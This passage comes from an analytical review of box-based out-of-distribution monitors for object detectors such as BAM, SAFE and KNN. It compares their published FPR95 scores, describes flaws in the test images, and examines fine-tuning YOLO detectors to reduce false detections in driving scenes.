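VOS also scored worse in this comparison than in its own paper. For BDD100K with RegNetX-4.0, Du and colleagues reported 36.61 on COCO and 27.24 on OpenImages. Against those figures, BAM would lose on COCO and win by only half a point on OpenImages. With ResNet-50, they reported 44.27 and 35.54, which BAM still beats by 6.5 and 4.3 points. They also found standard deviations of around one to two points between training runs, but most of the gaps between the two sets of VOS scores are larger than that, so BAM's lead over VOS on BDD100K is probably smaller than the table suggests.

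### Two choices in the design

Wu and colleagues also compared the two layers of the classifier head on KITTI. They write that FC1 gives better results on this dataset, but in their results FC2 had the lower FPR95 in four of six cases. The largest gaps were on OpenImages, where FPR95 was 3.35 with FC1 and 1.63 with FC2 for ResNet-50, and 7.25 and 5.07 for RegNetX-4.0. On the other two photo collections, the layers differed by less than one point.

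The team also varied ρ between 100 and 300 and found little effect, with BAM remaining better than VOS throughout. Engineers therefore do not have to find an exact value for ρ. A larger value also means fewer boxes to store and check.

### SAFE and features from earlier layers

Wu and colleagues did not compare BAM with SAFE, another method that leaves the detector unchanged. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues released *SAFE* as a preprint (2022) and published it at the computer vision conference ICCV (2023), both before BAM appeared.

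SAFE uses features from four layers of the backbone, which come before the classifier head. For each detection, it takes the part of each layer's output that lies inside the bounding box and joins the four parts into one vector. A small separate network then classifies the vector as normal or abnormal. To train this network without OoD objects, Wilson and colleagues slightly alter the pixels of each training image in the direction that most increases the detector's error, and the network learns to distinguish the altered objects from the originals.

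In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) later reran SAFE and VOS and introduced PLUM, a method that measures how far a detection's backbone features lie from the average of each class. The next table lists the FPR95 figures for detectors trained on BDD100K with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Method | Measured by | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
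| VOS | Du and colleagues | 44.27 | 35.54 |
| VOS | Wu and colleagues | 48.93 | 41.85 |
| VOS | Lee and colleagues | 45.88 | 37.00 |
| BAM | Wu and colleagues | 37.77 | 31.25 |
| SAFE | Wilson and colleagues | 32.56 | 16.04 |
| SAFE | Lee and colleagues | 23.85 | 13.95 |
| PLUM | Lee and colleagues | 24.35 | 13.87 |

SAFE did better than BAM on both photo collections, and on OpenImages it let through only about half as many OoD detections. The teams did not all use the same trained detector: the BAM paper's scored 31.5 on mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, and the benchmark's ordinary detector scored 31.2. That small difference is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap, but only a test of both methods on the same detections could confirm this. BAM improved on VOS in 2024, but these figures do not support calling it the best method then available.

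The choice of layer may be part of the reason. Lee and colleagues applied their distance measure at several points in a detector trained on BDD100K. With a single threshold for all detections, the average FPR95 on COCO and OpenImages was 38.8% at the end of the backbone, 78.0% at FC1 and 60.2% at FC2. They argue that the later layers serve only to tell the known classes apart, so training need not preserve the information that distinguishes an unknown object. BAM draws its boxes in layers where this measure did much worse than at the end of the backbone. Lee and colleagues did not test boxes, whose performance might drop less at these layers.

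Lee and colleagues also grouped ID detections by size and by whether the bounding box touched the edge of the image, and found that a single threshold can reject very different shares of each group. A threshold that rejected 5% of detections overall rejected almost none in one group and 36.6% in another. BAM's 95% target is also an overall rate, so it could hide similar differences. At a junction, a monitor would be of little use if it rejected a third of the cars at the edge of the image, even if it accepted most other cars.

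### Speed

BAM only compares features with stored bounds, and a graphics processor can make these comparisons in parallel. On KITTI, it added 0.3 milliseconds to a detection time of 40.8 milliseconds, an increase of less than 1%.

BDD100K contains far more cars, and BAM stored about 7,000 boxes for that class alone. At 2,048 bounds per box, that is about 14 million numbers, or about 57 megabytes at four bytes each. For an image with 1,000 proposed regions, BAM increased the processing time from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds, or about 10%. The 1.65% overhead given in the paper's introduction matches neither measurement. At ten images a second, the detector and monitor together would still finish before the next image arrived, with less than 6 milliseconds to spare.

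## Do the box monitors hold up on corrected tests and newer detectors?

BAM's 2024 scores rest on the assumption that the everyday photographs used as OoD tests show no cars, pedestrians or other known classes. Du and colleagues assembled most of these test sets for VOS, and later teams reused them. In 2025, BAM's five developers, including Cheng, found that this assumption was wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results at the robotics conference IROS, and Wu and colleagues extended them in a 2026 journal article.

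### Known objects in the OoD photographs

The tests count every detection in an OoD photograph as a mistake that the filter should reject. If a photograph of a camel also shows a parked car, the filter should accept the car, but the test counts this as an error.

Cheng and his colleagues searched 1,852 OpenImages photographs with a detector that recognises more than 500 classes. It found known objects in only 104 of them, but those photographs contained 220 known objects, about 13% of everything the tested detectors reported.

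Suppose a filter accepts 60 of 200 detections in OoD photographs, an FPR95 of 30%. If 26 of the 200 are really cars and the filter accepts 25 of those, it has let through only 35 of 174 OoD objects, or 20%. In the actual measurements, the faulty photographs raised FPR95 by a similar amount, 5.58 percentage points for a detector trained on BDD100K and 9.85 points for one trained on PASCAL VOC.

The BDD100K test penalizes good filters most. One that rejected every OoD object and accepted 95% of known ones would still score about 13%. BAM's best score on this test in 2024 was lower, at 8.52%, so either the 2024 detector reported fewer known objects in the photographs, or BAM was rejecting real cars and people in them.

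*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports the same fault in the COCO and OpenImages test sets. For example, "dining table" is a PASCAL VOC class, but some OoD photographs show laid tables where only the cutlery, glasses and food are labelled.

### OoD objects in the ID images

The images used to set the filter's threshold have the opposite fault, because some contain unlabelled OoD objects. He and colleagues estimated the share at 16.52% for BDD100K's test images and 8.69% for PASCAL VOC's.

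Suppose a detector reports 1,000 cars in such images, so the filter may reject 50. If 40 of these "cars" are camels and score as the least familiar, rejecting them leaves only 10 rejections for real cars. With correct labels, the filter could reject all 40 camels and also 48 of the 960 real cars. This stricter threshold would catch more OoD objects elsewhere. The camels also make BAM's boxes grow more than they should.

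The share of images probably overstates the problem, because an unlabelled object affects the threshold only if the detector detects it as a known class. OoD objects made up about 4% of the objects counted in BDD100K, and He and colleagues do not report how much these objects change FPR95.

Unusual ID objects also loosen the threshold, even when they are correctly labelled. Some birds in PASCAL VOC have such rare shapes or colours that a filter ranks them as more anomalous than most OoD objects, so a threshold that admits these birds also admits many OoD objects. When He and colleagues removed such outliers, BAM's FPR95 on OpenImages fell from 53.1% to 44.8%. The scores with outliers included are still the better guide, because a monitor in a car has to cope with unusual-looking pedestrians.

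### Recognising the camera instead of the object

Even with perfect labels, the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images would come from different collections, so a filter could score well by distinguishing dashboard-camera images from holiday photographs, regardless of the objects in them.

In 2022, before BAM, Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues described a monitor in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*. They recorded the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's values in a late layer of a detector. Their monitor treats values within about two standard deviations of the mean as normal. It makes one check per image, comparing the share of abnormal neurons with the shares in 100 calibration images.

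The detector was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. When Hashemi and colleagues tested 100 images from KITTI, which also shows German streets, every image triggered more abnormal neurons than any calibration image. The monitor may therefore be useful for detecting a change of camera, but this result does not show that it would detect an unfamiliar object, such as a camel. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) later combined these ranges with the clustered boxes of Henzinger and colleagues.

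Lee and colleagues tested newer filters for this weakness by giving them boxes that contained only background. They measured AUROC, the probability that a filter ranks a random in-distribution example as more familiar than a random out-of-distribution one. A filter unaffected by the image's source should score 50% on these boxes. On BDD100K, SAFE was about 43 points from 50, VOS about 13, and a nearest-neighbour filter between 4 and 8.

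In another check, Lee and colleagues took the ID objects from COCO, which also supplied the OoD objects, instead of PASCAL VOC, and SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points. Some of SAFE's lead over BAM may therefore come from recognising the type of photograph. Lee and colleagues did not test BAM, so it is unknown how far BAM's scores depend on the same shortcut. They also kept the original OoD photographs, although they cite the count of known objects in them.

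### BAM against nearest neighbours

YOLO detectors find and classify all objects in a single pass, without first proposing regions as Faster R-CNN does. This makes them fast, but harder to monitor through their internal features. Montoya and colleagues tried only output-based filters on YOLOv8 because they found no internal features that belonged to a single detection. He, Wu and Bensalem had already adapted box monitors to YOLO in an exploratory study in 2024. The 2025 paper, which Cheng co-wrote, describes the filters' performance on YOLO at that point as better than on Faster R-CNN but "still far from satisfactory".

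For the new tests, He and colleagues built two sets of about 1,000 OpenImages photographs each. Near-OoD contains objects that resemble the known classes, while Far-OoD contains less similar objects and some scenes with no recognisable object. They used a detector to remove photographs with known objects, then checked the rest by hand.

They compared BAM with several other filters, including KNN (k-nearest neighbours), which measures how far a detection's features are from the most similar features recorded in training. The detectors were YOLOv10 models that the team had fine-tuned to report fewer OoD objects. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with outliers included.

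| Known classes | Test set | BAM, 2025 paper | KNN, 2025 paper | BAM, journal version | KNN, journal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Near-OoD | 60.1 | 60.6 | 48.8 | 56.8 |
| PASCAL VOC | Far-OoD | 67.1 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 60.3 |
| BDD100K | Near-OoD | 69.4 | 59.7 | 78.2 | 69.9 |
| BDD100K | Far-OoD | 79.4 | 69.9 | 75.3 | 67.1 |

On the driving data, KNN led by 8 to 10 points in both versions. The PASCAL VOC results are mixed. The fine-tuned detectors reported so few OoD objects that small gaps mean little. In the 2025 paper, both PASCAL VOC gaps amount to about two detections. BAM's 8-point lead on Near-OoD in the journal version is more substantial.

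He and colleagues' BDD100K results do not support their claim that BAM, like KNN, consistently outperforms the other filters. On Far-OoD, a confidence-based filter called SCALE let through 77.2%, slightly less than BAM. On Near-OoD, a filter based on distance from an average feature vector tied with BAM.

These percentages cannot be compared directly with BAM's 2024 scores, which look much better, because the photographs and detectors are different and the fine-tuning had already removed most of the false detections. Suppose a detector mistakes 100 OoD objects for known ones and a filter accepts 40 of them, an FPR95 of 40%. Fine-tuning then removes 80 of the 100, mostly the easy cases, and the filter accepts 14 of the remaining 20. FPR95 rises to 70%, although the number of accepted errors falls from 40 to 14. KNN's results follow this pattern. On BDD100K's Near-OoD test, it accepted 42%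 of the original detector's errors and 54% of those left after fine-tuning.

It is less clear whether KNN also beats BAM on Faster R-CNN. On the old BDD100K tests, Lee and colleagues measured KNN's FPR95 at 42.5% on COCO and 39.4% on OpenImages, while BAM had scored 37.8% and 31.3% in 2024 with the same type of backbone. However, the two teams ran their tests separately, and both used the faulty photographs. The journal article's preprint also covers Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, but it prints identical BDD100K results for both. Two such different detectors are unlikely to match on every figure, so these results are not reliable evidence about either.

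### Changing the detector

The team's main remedy is to stop the detector from reporting OoD objects in the first place. They call these false reports hallucinations, meaning detections that give an OoD object a known class. For the 2025 paper, they retrained YOLOv10 in three steps:

1. Choose classes that resemble the known ones without belonging to them. The language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested candidates from Caltech 256, a collection of object photographs, and the researchers checked them.
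2. Collect about 2,000 photographs of these classes and remove any that contain known objects.
3. Train the detector for another 20 passes through the original data and the new photographs together, treating everything in the new photographs as background.

The classification part of the training objective becomes

L = L_train + λ L_prox

L_train is the usual penalty for errors on the original images. L_prox penalises the detector for reporting anything in the new photographs, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

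The journal version gives these totals for BDD100K, with Near-OoD and Far-OoD combined:

| System | Hallucinations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original YOLOv10 | 1,367 | |
| Original with KNN | 734 | 46% |
| Fine-tuned | 218 | 84% |
| Fine-tuned with KNN | 127 | 91% |

Fine-tuning alone removed far more hallucinations than KNN alone. In the journal abstract, the 91% reduction is attributed to fine-tuning, but according to the counts, it is the result of fine-tuning and KNN combined. Fine-tuning also helped with objects unlike the known classes. In the 2025 paper, hallucinations fell by about 80% on both Near-OoD and Far-OoD, although the new training photographs showed only objects similar to the known classes.

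Mean average precision (mAP) fell by about one point. For each class, average precision summarises how precise the detector remains as its confidence threshold is lowered to find more of the real objects, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Because it covers many thresholds, mAP could stay almost unchanged even if the detector became less confident about everything, including real cars. Comparing how many real objects the two detectors find at the same threshold would show whether this happened.

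The team also tracked hallucinations on the new test sets during training, before choosing which version of the detector to use. This may make the result look slightly better than it should, though the counts had levelled off after a few passes.

KNN's contribution looks smaller after counting its false alarms. A BDD100K image contains about 19 known objects, so a filter that keeps 95% of ID detections wrongly marks about one known object per image as OoD. After fine-tuning, KNN removed 91 hallucinations from roughly 2,000 OoD photographs, or about one per 22 photographs. Its threshold also appears to have been stricter than the 95% rule allows with outliers included, because it let through 127 of 218 hallucinations (58%), while its FPR95 scores in the earlier table correspond to around 150.

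Lee and colleagues spread such false alarms more evenly by grouping detections by size and contact with the image edge and giving each group its own threshold. In their filter for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, this kept the share of rejected ID detections between 2.6% and 5.8% in every group. The technique works with any score, so engineers could apply it to BAM's distance from the nearest box, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

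The team chose KNN for the combined system, and Wu and colleagues now describe the gains from better filters alone as "incremental". But fine-tuning, unlike BAM, requires permission to change the detector.

Cheng has also applied boxes to language models. *LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan, Bensalem and Cheng, 2025) draws boxes around features from the layers added when a model is fine-tuned for a specialist subject, and rejects questions whose features fall outside them.

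### The errors that remain

The journal version sorts the remaining hallucinations into three kinds, using a fine-tuned YOLO detector with KNN on PASCAL VOC:

- **Close resemblance:** the detector labels a white tiger cub "cat" and a narrow bench "chair".
- **Misleading surroundings:** a monkey on grass becomes a bird, and an offshore drilling platform becomes a boat.
- **Similar outlines:** a plant with a bird-like posture becomes a bird, and a clothed sculpture of a bear becomes a person.

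A filter that works on the detector's features is unlikely to catch such errors if those features reflect the grass or the outline more than the animal. The examples come from everyday photographs, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind of error would occur on a road.

Counting hallucinations also leaves out OoD objects that the detector misses. Montoya and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K produced no detections in 59% of the OpenImages test photographs. FPR95 excludes those photographs because they give a filter nothing to accept or reject.

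They therefore built a new benchmark from photographs they had checked by hand, and measured what share of the labelled OoD objects each system located and marked as unknown. For detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, the average was about 14% on objects similar to the known classes. For BDD100K detectors, tested on the least similar objects, it was about 3% with most types of filter and 9% with those using internal features. Similar objects were easier to find but also more likely to receive a known label. The benchmark includes a nearest-neighbour filter but not BAM.

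The fine-tuning remedy teaches the detector to treat OoD objects as background, so it can make the detector ignore real obstacles. Cheng and his colleagues want to prevent errors such as emergency braking for a pedestrian who is not there, and for that purpose the detector should ideally detect no OoD objects. But if a camel is standing in the road, BAM can change its label from "car" to "OoD" and keep its box in the output, so the vehicle still has an obstacle to brake for. A fine-tuned detector that treats the camel as background gives the vehicle nothing to react to, yet this would count as a success on the Near-OoD and Far-OoD tests.
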